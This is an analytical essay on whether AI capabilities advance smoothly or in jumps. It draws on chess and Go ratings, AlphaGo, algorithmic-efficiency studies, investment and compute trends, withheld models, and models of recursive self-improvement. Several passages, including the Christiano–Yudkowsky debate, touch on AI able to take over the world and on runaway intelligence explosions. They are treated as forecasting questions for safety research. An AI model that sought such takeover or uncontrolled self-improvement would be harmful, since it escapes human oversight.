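It is less clear how much of this applies to AI. The study covers only problems with exact answers and leaves out chess and machine learning, where nobody can prove that an answer is the best possible. Some theoretical gains are also useless in practice. For example, the fastest known methods for multiplying large tables of numbers have so much overhead that nobody seems to use them. Sherry and Thompson found that such cases are exceptions, however.

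### Chess

Chess has one of the longest records of progress in any part of AI. The usual measure is the Elo rating, which is based on the results of games. As Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) explains, a higher rating means that a player is more likely to win. If a player is *d* points ahead of an opponent, their expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

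1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 50 points gives an expected score of 57%, and a lead of 200 gives 76%.

Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades, and the noisy evidence is consistent with hardware accounting for half of that gain. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, they took about 49 years to go from beginner level to a higher rating than any person's. They passed that point in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2,902 and the best human rating was Garry Kasparov's 2,851. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in a match nine years earlier, but winning one match didn't mean it was the stronger player overall.

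The largest departure from trend in chess programs' ratings came in 2008. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) and puts the departure at four years ahead of trend. Elsewhere the group gives a figure of just over five years. Both are well short of the ten years it requires for a discontinuity.

Even this lead came partly from better hardware. In 2008 SSDF switched to computers with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, which raised the average program's rating by 120 points. A new version of Rybka took first place on the list at the same time. At 50 points a year, a four-year lead is 200 points, so the new computers could account for more than half of it. Grace found that the new Rybka also jumped on two other rating lists that hadn't changed their hardware, so it was a real advance too. On one of those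 lists, almost all the progress between 2006 and 2013 came in that jump. The leading program on that list changed a dozen other times, but those changes were hardly visible in the ratings.

### Was AlphaGo a jump?

Go, a board game in which players surround territory with stones, was much harder for computers. Players measure differences in strength by the number of extra stones the weaker player needs at the start to make the game even. By this measure, Go programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Progress was less steady than in chess. In an annual contest against strong young players, the number of extra stones programs needed fell from 17 to 13 in one year, and at another point didn't change for three years.

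In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the European Go champion Fan Hui. Five months later it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Yudkowsky cites this as a break in the trend that needed little new technology. Going from a strong amateur to a top professional in four years seemed to him an enormous leap, and he thinks the break surprised people who shared Hanson's expectation of smooth progress.

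In their 2021 debate, Christiano replied that the best programs of 2012 had been only four or five stones weaker than the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. That gap was about what the old trend predicted, and greater computing power during play explained one of the stones. But he conceded that this AlphaGo was a first version that kept improving fast, so it was fairer to judge the project by its final system. Measured in stones, he thought it was perhaps six years ahead of the trend.

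Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen stones as the measure in hindsight because they made AlphaGo look predictable, and he suggested Elo ratings instead. Christiano answered that his graph of Go progress dated from 2014, but he redid the calculation using Elo. The final system was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, and the earlier rate of progress was about 200 points a year. By that measure, Go programs had made 16 years of progress in five years, which put them 11 years ahead of the trend. He subtracted at least two years for better hardware, and more because ratings from games between versions of the same program exaggerate differences. His best guess was that the lead was probably about ten years, just enough for a moderate discontinuity.

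That lead built up over several versions. The table uses the ratings in DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, the final system, and a 2012 figure worked out from Christiano's estimate.

| Program | Date | Elo rating | Gain in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best program of 2012 | 2012 | about 1,985 | |
| AlphaGo, against Fan Hui | October 2015 | 3,144 | 5.8 |
| AlphaGo, against Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 3,739 | 3.0 |
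| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 5.6 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 1.6 |

AlphaGo Master made the largest leap between two versions, which put it almost five years ahead of trend. A discontinuity has to be a single advance, so Go had a discontinuity if the whole AlphaGo project counts as one advance, but not if each version counts separately. This distinction would hardly matter to DeepMind's competitors, since the company gained a decade on everyone else in about two years.

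Christiano attributes DeepMind's lead in Go to spending. Individuals, pairs and university groups had written the earlier Go programs, while DeepMind had a large, well-funded team. He expects such leaps in areas where few people have been trying, not in powerful AI, which many people are competing to build. But neither he nor Yudkowsky had figures for spending on Go, and Christiano admitted that he didn't know in much detail what had happened.

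AlphaZero, DeepMind's next program, allows a rough test of Christiano's explanation because it also played chess, which programmers had worked on far more than Go. In the 1,000-game match that DeepMind reported in 2018, it won 155 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, lost 6 and drew the rest. Its score of 57% corresponds to a lead of about 52 Elo points, or one year of progress at the old rate. This may understate the difference because strong programs draw so often. Still, methods closely related to those that had put DeepMind about ten years ahead in Go put it only slightly ahead in chess, as Christiano's explanation predicts.

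### Other famous advances in AI

AlexNet, a neural network that recognised objects in photographs, won the ImageNet contest in 2012. The computer scientist Yann LeCun said that other researchers were stunned to see it get 15% error "when everyone else gets 25%", in an email that Grace quotes. The winning error rates in the two previous contests had been about 28% and 26%. AlexNet was roughly three to five years ahead of that trend, depending on whether one expects errors to fall by a fixed amount or a fixed percentage each year. However, two earlier results barely establish a trend. LeCun stressed that the method was well established. In his view, the winners succeeded because they ran it very efficiently on graphics processors, trained it on a large set of pictures and spent eight months trying out improvements.

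EfficientZero, a program from 2021, learned to play Atari games from about two hours of play. Yudkowsky's first reaction was that the result, if true, refuted Christiano's view as applied to current AI. By one outside estimate, the best version of DeepMind's earlier program MuZero would have needed about four times as much play to do as well. Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought improvements of about fourfold and twofold. At that pace, a fourfold gain is about 16 months of progress, so EfficientZero was only a few months ahead of trend. He added that few people had been working on the problem, and that he would be much more surprised if the advance proved crucial for something valuable, such as robotics.

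AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a harder case for Christiano because many academic groups had worked on the problem for decades, testing their methods in a contest every two years. On the hardest proteins, the best typical score stayed around 40 out of 100 for about a decade, then rose to nearly 60 with the first AlphaFold in 2018 and 87 with AlphaFold 2 in 2020. The 2020 result was a huge break from the trend of the decade before DeepMind entered, but about a year ahead of the trend from 2016 to 2018. Yudkowsky attributes the result to DeepMind alone knowing how to combine so many existing ideas in one system. If he is right, competition failed to prevent a leap because the other groups lacked that ability.

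### Better algorithms for language models

Researchers measure algorithmic progress in language models by how much less computation developers need to reach the same performance. This reduction is the algorithmic part of Davidson's effective compute, and published estimates of it range from about threefold to about sixtyfold a year.

Anson Ho and colleagues got the lower figure in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They compared how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text and found that the computation needed for a given quality halved about every eight months. The uncertainty range is five to 14 months, equivalent to a 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold reduction a year. Aaron Scher's 2025 estimate of about sixtyfold is for how much less computation a developer needs to match a score that someone else has already reached. It includes gains from better training data and from learning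 from stronger models' answers, which help the leading developer much less.

Such a wide range makes it hard to say whether any new method was a jump. An idea that cut the necessary computation tenfold would equal about two years of progress at the lower rate and less than seven months at the higher one. To equal ten years of progress at the lower rate, an idea would have to cut computation almost 60,000-fold.

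In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in the efficiency of AI algorithms between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of those years and found that together these innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated from other studies that other innovations added less than another tenfold, which left a factor of more than 220 unexplained.

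Most of the missing gain came from the transformer, the network design that language models have used since about 2018. Its advantage over the previous design, the LSTM, grew with the amount of computation used in training. If the new design needs half as much computation as the old one in a small model, and this advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in scale, then after four such increases it needs one thirty-second as much. Sherry and Thompson found that replacing one ordinary algorithm with another also helps far more on a large problem than on a small one. Gundlach and colleagues added up all the effects and could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the transformer.

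This complicates the question of whether progress comes from a few large innovations or many small ones. One innovation, the transformer, accounted for most of the gain, which fits Yudkowsky's picture of AI better than Hanson's. But it didn't produce a jump of thousands of times when it appeared in 2017, because most of its value came later, as developers trained larger models. Progress was smooth partly because computation grew smoothly. If a developer first tried such an idea when computation was already abundant, much more of the gain could arrive at once. The estimates for the largest models extrapolate from results on small ones, so the transformer's exact share is uncertain.

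### What so few cases can show

Six of these histories have a usable trend: SAT, mixed-integer programming, factoring, chess, Go and image recognition. If Go counts as the only one with a ten-year lead, the rate is one in six, or 17%, compared with 53% of the trends in AI Impacts' collection. But one case in six is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to over 60%. If the true rate for software were also 53%, there would still be about an 8% chance of finding at most one such lead among six trends. These cases are therefore only weak evidence that software progresses more smoothly than other technologies, and the difference could also arise because AI Impacts collected suspected jumps.

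The AI cases aren't independent either. AlexNet, AlphaGo, AlphaFold 2 and the transformer all belong to one wave of work on large neural networks, and three of the four came from Google or a laboratory it owns. They could reflect the peculiarities of that wave and that company as much as any general feature of AI.

The ten-year threshold is also much harder to reach in some of these fields than in others. In chess, ten years of progress is 500 Elo points, enough for an expected score of 95% against the previous best program. In Go, it is 2,000 points. A Go program that scored 99% against its best predecessor would represent only about four years of progress.

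The choice of comparison within software matters as much as the choice between software and bridges. The closest match for AI's average performance over many tasks is a solver's average speed over many problems, which usually rose steadily. A particular ability, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network, may be more like a solver's performance on a single SAT problem. Within two years, some of those problems went from out of reach to solved almost instantly.

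## Whether investment, competition and compute keep AI progress smooth

People who expect AI to improve steadily give two main reasons. The first is that companies will compete for any big improvement that is within reach and valuable, so they will use up the easy leaps long before AI becomes extremely powerful. The second is that an AI's ability depends largely on how much computation went into training it, and developers increase that amount fairly steadily.

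### Using up the easy leaps

AI Impacts' imaginary gun, which becomes 100 times more useful when its bullets travel faster than 500 metres a second, shows how the economic argument works. Suppose a gun this fast would cost 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one today, and better methods halve this cost every year. Nobody will make it until its cost falls below the 100-fold gain, which will take a little over three years. Competing manufacturers will then rush to produce it without waiting for it to become cheap, so when it arrives it will cost nearly as much as it is worth.

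In this example, competition removes the sudden profit but not the sudden jump in bullet speed. Likewise, an AI that barely repaid an enormous cost could still do things that no earlier AI could, including dangerous ones. For ability to improve smoothly, there must also be intermediate systems that are worth paying for.

Christiano thinks AI will be hugely profitable before it is able to take over the world. In a passage of "Takeoff speeds" that he and Yudkowsky discuss in their debate, he imagines someone raising enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, he argues, it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much to train one that could merely transform the world, and collecting six months of huge profits. He added in the debate that he is generally surprised when research produces something worth far more than it cost, though a tenfold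 return wouldn't surprise him if someone had picked the case because it went well.

Yudkowsky doubts that companies can profit from the intermediate steps. He thinks regulation blocks most modest improvements, so only very large ones are profitable. A digital currency 10% better than e-gold would have been as illegal as e-gold, and only something as different as Bitcoin could get around the authorities. Christiano replied that AI could improve factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and much else, and that at least one country would probably be willing to build them.

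Grace asked whether trends jump less when people put more effort directly into improving them, but left the question for later research, and it still seems to be open. The closest evidence in her report is that product features had more discontinuities than measures of overall performance, which people presumably care about more. That fits the economic argument, but she didn't measure effort.

Her case studies do show how competition can fail to prevent a jump. After the first transatlantic telegraph cable broke down in 1858, people knew what a working cable could do, but the next working one took eight years, mostly for lack of support. One businessman, Cyrus Field, seems to have led all five attempts and raised money for them. Germany's Paris Gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone wanted it. It fired small shells and was accurate enough only to hit a city, but the army wanted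 to frighten Parisians.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic is a stronger counterexample because several teams were competing to make it. The *Daily Mail* had offered a large cash prize, and competitors prepared to fly as soon as the First World War ended. The winning flight was still centuries ahead of the trend for ships, because an aeroplane that could fly only most of the way was no use. Competition may have made the flight happen sooner, but it couldn't create useful intermediate steps.

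### When investment itself jumps

The economic argument also assumes that investment grows gradually. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, which Grace presumes was a sharp increase over earlier spending on explosives research. She notes that people seem not to have realized that nuclear weapons were possible until it was already well worth trying to build them on a huge scale, so they had no reason to invest in them earlier.

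Something similar could happen in AI if one impressive result persuaded a company to spend far more. Yudkowsky expects a slightly worse AI to come before the decisive one, but the earlier AI may not be the one that convinces the company's board to "go all in". In that case, it would not have attracted the investment that Christiano's argument requires.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano estimated that in 2021 the world was spending roughly $10 billion a year on AI research and development, and $100 billion on the hardware side. He expected spending to grow into the trillions before AI transformed the world. A newcomer would then find it much harder to pull ahead than DeepMind did in Go, where it competed with individuals and small groups. But he conceded that his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if people went from having spent $100 billion on research in all of history to spending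 $1 trillion in a single year.

That would be an extraordinary increase. If spending grows by a constant factor *g* each year, then after many years

this year's spending / all earlier spending = *g* − 1

When spending doubles every year, each year's spending equals everything spent before it. For each year's spending to be ten times everything spent before it, spending would have to grow elevenfold a year. By 2026 the largest technology companies were putting hundreds of billions of dollars a year into data centres and other capital projects, but their spending had grown far more slowly than elevenfold a year. Capital spending is also an imperfect measure of research spending, since data centres serve customers too.

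Total spending on AI can grow smoothly even if spending on one approach jumps. Yudkowsky suggested that the decisive system might belong to an unusual kind of AI on which someone spends a billion dollars before anyone else has spent a hundred million. Investment in that approach would grow tenfold, but the billion dollars would be only 0.1% of a trillion-dollar industry. Christiano thought this unlikely because he expected the crucial technology to closely resemble the technology already earning money.

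Rivals can also be slow to compete away a lead. Christiano said in the debate that Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, charged a tenfold markup. Yudkowsky thought this looked odd given Christiano's view of competition. Christiano answered that Nvidia had historically sold too few chips for its lead to be worth much to a rival. But he admitted he had expected Google to compete harder for this market and had apparently been wrong.

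### From money to computation to ability

The technical argument has three steps: money buys computation, computation improves training, and better training makes AI more useful.

The amount of computation used to train leading AI models has grown fairly steadily. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, is 5 × 10²⁶, though it labels this figure speculative. These estimates imply a 24-fold increase in 28 months, or about fourfold a year. Developers need chips, buildings and electricity to train larger models, so they can't easily increase the amount of computation a thousandfold in a short time. But a company that already has many machines can increase it suddenly by moving them all from other work to one model.

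The table shows how far ahead of a fourfold annual trend a sudden increase in computation would put a model.

| Sudden increase in training computation | Years of growth at fourfold a year |
|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.7 |
| 100-fold | 3.3 |
| 1,000-fold | 5.0 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 10.0 |

Extra hardware alone is therefore very unlikely to produce a jump of ten years. A jump of two or three years is easier to imagine, and would be a large change at the present pace of AI progress.

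For the second step, researchers have found regular relationships called scaling laws. They measure a language model's "loss", meaning how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that when developers choose the size of the model well and have enough data,

loss ∝ computation^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computation therefore reduces the loss by about 11%, and fourfold annual growth reduces it by about 7% a year. This relationship held over a very wide range of model sizes, which is why many people expect the next, larger model to be only somewhat better than the last. But a scaling law describes what happens when developers scale up the same method, so it can't be used to predict what a different method would achieve.

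Steady growth in training computation doesn't guarantee steady growth in ability, because better methods and data can affect ability at least as much. According to Epoch AI's figures, Kimi K2.5, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in January 2026, used roughly a quarter as much training computation as GPT-4 but scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), compared with GPT-4's 126. Grok 4 used about eight times the estimated computation of GPT-5 and scored about three points lower.

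The last step, from lower loss to useful ability, is the least regular. A model may show no sign of some skills until it predicts text well enough. Epoch AI fits a curve for each benchmark that predicts a model's score from its ECI. Where the curve is steep, as it is when a test's tasks are all about equally hard, steady progress in general ability can look like a sudden rise in the score.

### What reasoning models did to the trend

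Reasoning models are the best recent test of how a new training method affects the trend. Their training relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores other models on the same scale.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* examined 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which set a record. Two straight lines meeting in April 2024 fitted the records better than a single line did. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before that date and 15 afterwards, or about 1.9 times as fast. This ratio is uncertain because there are so few records, with a 90% range of 1.3 to 3.1. Epoch AI didn't test whether a smooth exponential curve would fit as well as the two lines.

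This looks like a change of pace without a jump, but the method couldn't have detected a jump because it required the lines to meet. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tried fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models. On three of its four measures, including the ECI, separate lines best predicted data they hadn't been fitted to. Reasoning models showed both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast.

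The jump may explain why the first analysis put the bend in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. In September 2024, o1-mini scored about 4 points more than the best model without reasoning that month. Two lines rising at Epoch AI's rates of 14 and 6 points a year get 8 points closer for each year they are traced back, so a 4-point gap in September would close six months earlier, in March. An analysis that assumes no jump would therefore put the bend at about that time, even if nothing unusual had happened until September.

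The jump was modest by historical standards, since a lead of 4 points equals about eight months of progress at the older rate. But it was unusual for AI. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models set new records on the index, raising the top score by about 36 points in total. The two largest steps, o1-mini and then o1, made up 35% of that gain, and each was about four times the average of the other 15. The scores are uncertain by several points, so the exact sizes of the steps are also uncertain.

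The ECI's scale is also partly a modelling choice. *General capability*, a forum post, compares it to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130. The real acceleration is smaller than it looks if 10 points near the top of the ECI represent less improvement than 10 points lower down, and larger if they represent more.

A new method can also speed up progress temporarily, as *METR time horizons now 10x/year* argues will happen with reinforcement learning. It estimates that time horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts slower growth once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of spending on computation. A company that uses 1% of its training computation for reinforcement learning can multiply that amount by 30 while increasing the total by only 29%. Once reinforcement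 learning uses half, doubling it increases the total by 50%, so it soon can't grow much faster than the total.

The post predicted this slowdown for 2026 or 2027. The ECI didn't show a slowdown in the first half of 2026. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the record ECI score rose by 12.5 points, or about 15 points a year.

### Hardware that a better method could use

A new method could cause a larger jump if it made good use of hardware that developers already had. Suppose the existing method gains little from using more than a hundredth of a company's machines, and somebody finds a method that keeps improving as machines are added, until all are in use. The company could immediately use 100 times as much computation, which equals more than three years of growth at the recent pace. AI Impacts thought a jump from hardware would need this kind of sudden opportunity.

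Competition can make AI progress smoother or more abrupt. It discourages companies from leaving most of their machines idle. But many of the busy machines are answering customers' questions or running small experiments rather than training the company's best model, and the company could reassign them if a new method looked promising enough. In a scenario Yudkowsky describes in Yudkowsky and Christiano, excited developers give a promising system ten times as much processor time. The investment that keeps ordinary progress steady also pays for the hardware that would make this possible.

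### How far ahead the leader is

If one company discovers a much better method, the effect depends partly on how soon others can copy it. GPT-4 held the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, according to Epoch AI, but no later model has led for as long as four months. The Decoder article *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

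These figures overstate how close the competition was, because the new leading model often came from the company that already led. In Epoch AI's list of records, the lead passed from one company to another in only nine of the 17 changes up to June 2026. OpenAI led three separate times between September 2024 and June 2026, for about six or seven months each time.

Rivals can catch up quickly, as they did after OpenAI released o1 in December 2024. At its release, o1 was 7.5 points ahead of the best model from any other company, or more than a year of progress at the older rate. About five weeks later DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1 and cut the gap to 3 points. By late February Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was within a point. Rivals closed most of the gap faster than its size suggested, partly because they had learned from OpenAI's release that reasoning models worked. A company that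 kept its discovery secret might stay ahead for longer.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026 they trailed the best closed models by four months on average, compared with three months in its earlier analysis of 2023 to 2025. The average gap was 8 ECI points, with a 90% range of 7 to 11, which is more than the roughly five points that four months of progress would produce at the recent pace.

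The two measures differ because Epoch AI measured the time gap leniently. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed model was clearly better, allowing for uncertainty in their scores. When it required the open model to score higher, the average delay rose to six months, equivalent to about 7 points. Epoch AI thinks the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones.

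In a similar comparison by country, Chinese models have been an average of 7 months behind American ones since 2023, and Epoch AI puts the range at 4 to 14 months.

All these gaps are tiny compared with the century-long leads in AI Impacts' historical count. But they come from a period when the leading companies mostly used similar methods and released their results, so they are weaker evidence of how far ahead a company could get with a method its rivals didn't know existed.

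### Progress that the public doesn't see

Public records of AI progress follow releases, and developers choose when to release. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano expected the usefulness of OpenAI's coding system Codex to rise smoothly, with the size of the visible steps depending on "arbitrary decisions about when to release something".

Suppose a company's best internal model improves by 14 ECI points a year. If the company releases a new version every seven weeks, each adds about 2 points. If it keeps its models private for six months, the next release adds 7 points at once, more than either o1-mini or o1 added to the record. Outsiders would see one of the largest steps in the index's history, even though progress inside the company had been steady. Competitors could hide this effect by releasing models in the meantime, so public progress would become much less smooth only if the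 leader was far ahead or several companies withheld models at the same time.

Epoch AI says that the leading laboratories don't always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, business or competition. Globaia, an educational website, describes METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which used Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR's figure was higher than the one Anthropic had published, mainly because it included newer, unreleased models. This is a second-hand account of one company, but it suggests that public models can give an outdated picture of progress inside a laboratory.

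The pauses in training during 2026 have a different effect, because they slow progress inside the company as well. At the recent pace, a company that stops training for a few weeks loses about a point of progress on the ECI, less than the uncertainty in most ECI scores. A long pause could be followed by a visible step. If the available computation kept growing fourfold a year, a company that stopped for six months would have twice as much for its next large model, and its researchers might also have found better methods. But a model that only brought scores back to the earlier trend wouldn't be a discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition.

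Withholding models is the more serious problem for anyone who hopes to learn from weaker systems first. The developer's staff can study each version, but outside researchers, governments and competitors may have to adjust to several versions' worth of progress at once when the developer releases a model.

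## Whether AI that improves AI breaks the comparison

AI already writes code and runs experiments for the next AI, whereas bridges never helped anyone design later bridges. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than people could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky says that people have no experience of such a process. They can't read their own source code or test changes on copies of themselves. If this makes AI a new kind of case, the history of bridges and ships may be a poor guide to it.

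People usually call this process recursive self-improvement, but they mean different things by it. METR (2026) explains that some writers mean any feedback from AI to AI research, others mean feedback strong enough to make growth speed up by itself, and others mean AI research done without people. AI clearly meets the loosest of these definitions, and the dispute is about how strong the feedback is.

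### Feedback in other technologies

AI Impacts thinks that feedback loops are common and rarely dominate. It adds that a loop in AI could produce something that looks much like a discontinuity but strictly isn't one, because each step would be only a little faster than the last. It would reconsider if someone found a strong reason to expect an unusually fast and lasting loop, or if quantitative modeling suggested very fast growth.

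Machine tools are a partial precedent for AI that improves AI, since a lathe with an accurate screw can cut the screws for a more accurate lathe. Chip-design software is a closer precedent, because engineers run it on existing computers to design the chips for new ones. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) adds writing, printing and digital networks, which let people share results so that others repeat less work.

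None of these feedback loops led to runaway progress. Chips improved fairly steadily for decades, but chipmakers needed more and more researchers to keep up the pace. Economists have found the same pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Each advance helped with the next, but not enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

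Economic growth may be an exception. For much of history, more people had more ideas, those ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. Many economists think this is why growth sped up over the centuries. The loop weakened when richer families stopped having more children.

Machine tools and chip-design software also left essential work to people. Programs placed billions of transistors, but people decided what the chip was for and invented the methods for making it. But AI might eventually do every part of AI research. The precedents are therefore good evidence that a technology that helps improve itself stays under control while people are still needed, and much weaker evidence about what happens once they aren't.

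### The nuclear pile as an analogy

Yudkowsky compares self-improving AI to Fermi's nuclear pile, where a tiny improvement can turn a chain reaction that dies out into one that keeps growing. The outcome depends on how many new neutrons each neutron leads to on average. If that number is 0.999, one neutron starts a chain that totals 1 + 0.999 + 0.999² and so on, or 1,000 neutrons, before it dies out. If the number is 1.001, the chain grows about 22,000-fold in 10,000 generations and keeps growing.

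Christiano argued in "Takeoff speeds" that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky agreed, but while Christiano was thinking of a gap of years, Yudkowsky suggested a month, or possibly an hour.

The analogy doesn't show how fast a system grows after it crosses the threshold. If each generation is 1.001 times the size of the last, doubling takes about 693 generations. A neutron generation lasts a small fraction of a second, but if an AI generation took four months, doubling would take about 231 years. Even Fermi's pile doubled only every two minutes, because a small share of the neutrons from fission come out seconds late.

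Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds a model of AI research with a similar threshold. His reproduction number is

(gain in research productivity from better AI × share of the gain that reaches the next AI) / rate at which further progress gets harder

Whether AI that improves AI can sustain its own progress depends on the ratio of a small improvement's effect in one development cycle to its effect in the cycle before. If this ratio is above 1, the effects grow with each cycle, and if it is below 1, they fade. Hiring more researchers or buying more computers speeds up progress without changing the ratio, so progress can be very fast even when the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself.

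Crossing the threshold would also be hard to notice in Burtsev's model. Growth in each improvement's effects starts from zero and rises smoothly, so at first it looks like an ordinary acceleration. The effects can multiply only once per development cycle, however fast the research becomes. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, they would grow at most 2.25-fold a year.

He also shows that several companies can cross the threshold together when none could alone. Suppose each of two equally matched companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own work and gets another 0.4 from the other's discoveries, for a total of 1.1. Hanson expected the sharing of discoveries to stop one project from getting far ahead. In this case sharing would keep the companies close, but it would also start the acceleration.

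A loop speeds things up even below the threshold. A pile at 0.5 turns one neutron into a total of two, a pile at 0.9 turns it into ten, and a pile at 0.99 turns it into a hundred. The same arithmetic applies to AI if the number of researchers and the amount of computing keep growing steadily. With a loop at half the threshold strength, long-run progress is twice as fast as without help from AI, and at nine-tenths it is ten times as fast.

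The disagreement about "first" then depends on how quickly the loop strengthens. If its strength rises from 0.5 to 1 over several years, people will see AI progress speed up enormously before the loop can sustain itself. If one new model takes it from 0.5 to above 1, they may see very little speedup beforehand. The early part of Christiano's mediocre stage has already lasted years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes employees copying short pieces of code from chatbots between 2023 and 2025, and agents writing entire files after that. But Yudkowsky could answer that the important stage is the last one before the threshold, and that it hasn't begun.

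### How strong the loop has to be

A simple model shows how the threshold affects growth. Let *R* be all the research done so far and *A* the capability of AI, and suppose *A* = *R*^*r*. Doubling *R* then multiplies *A* by 2^*r*. Now suppose AI does all the research, so *R* grows by *A* each year. The proportional growth rate of *A* is then *r* × *R*^(*r* − 1). As research accumulates, growth speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if *r* is below 1. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^((1 − *r*)/*r*) times as long as the one before.

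If the first doubling takes a year, the model gives these results:

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 4 months | 6.3 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 4.8 years | 24.6 years |

At *r* = 1.2, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into a little over nine years. Something would stop the process before then, but until it did, the takeoff would be fast but continuous, with no jump.

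Researchers can estimate *r* from past progress. When growth is steady, *r* equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have roughly tripled each year, which puts *r* at about 1, the threshold. But the estimates of efficiency growth they review range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for all improvements together. If research effort tripled each year, *r* could be from 0.4 to 2.1.

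In two studies of past progress in software, by Erdil and colleagues in 2024 and by Eth and Davidson in 2025, better algorithms helped researchers find the next ones, but not enough for growth to keep speeding up by itself. For that, AI would also have to add to the research effort.

In the simple model, AI does all the research and doubling *A* doubles its pace. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how much each improvement in AI increases research. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If *r* is 1, the loop sustains itself when those 4.5 points double the research effort, which means about 15% more research per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

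To see how close AI companies are, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower and came out in February 2025 with Anthropic's first coding agent. They assume AI did little for engineers' productivity at that time. In 2026, engineers at Anthropic estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the loop would have a little over half the strength it needs.

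The result depends heavily on uncertain numbers. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. If it were twofold, the loop would be at less than a third of the threshold. If the gain were fourfold but *r* were 2.1 instead of 1, the loop would be about 20% above the threshold. The average could also hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, the recent rate would be 19% per point, enough to cross the threshold. In the METR note, two of the paper's authors called the calculation very loose and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

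The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. By the arithmetic of the pile, a loop that weak would speed up long-run progress by only 11–25%. Cunningham's model, with *r* at 1, gives the same strength if AI has made research about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive since early 2025. That range overlaps with the gains of 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported in a METR survey. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

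### What could stop it

Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay there. Suppose training an AI requires two processes that each use half the computation, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they cut that process's computation to zero, training becomes only twice as efficient, and the loop stalls until someone improves the other. Some processes also have natural limits. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think "growth spurts" are likely. Burtsev likewise finds that self-amplifying growth can end as the remaining improvements get harder, although a major new idea could restart it.

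People may limit how fast AI can improve AI, if AI lacks the judgement to choose good problems or if someone has to check its work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude produces more code.

Computing power is another possible limit. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and other work that didn't go directly into a released model. A million AI researchers with good ideas would still have to share the available machines. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well extra researchers can make up for fewer experiments, but their results were inconclusive. This is probably the most important gap in the evidence, because whether AI research can speed up without many more chips largely depends on the answer.

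New algorithms may also need more computing power to be worth much, as the transformer did. In that case, a company with a fixed number of chips could discover excellent algorithms and get little from them.

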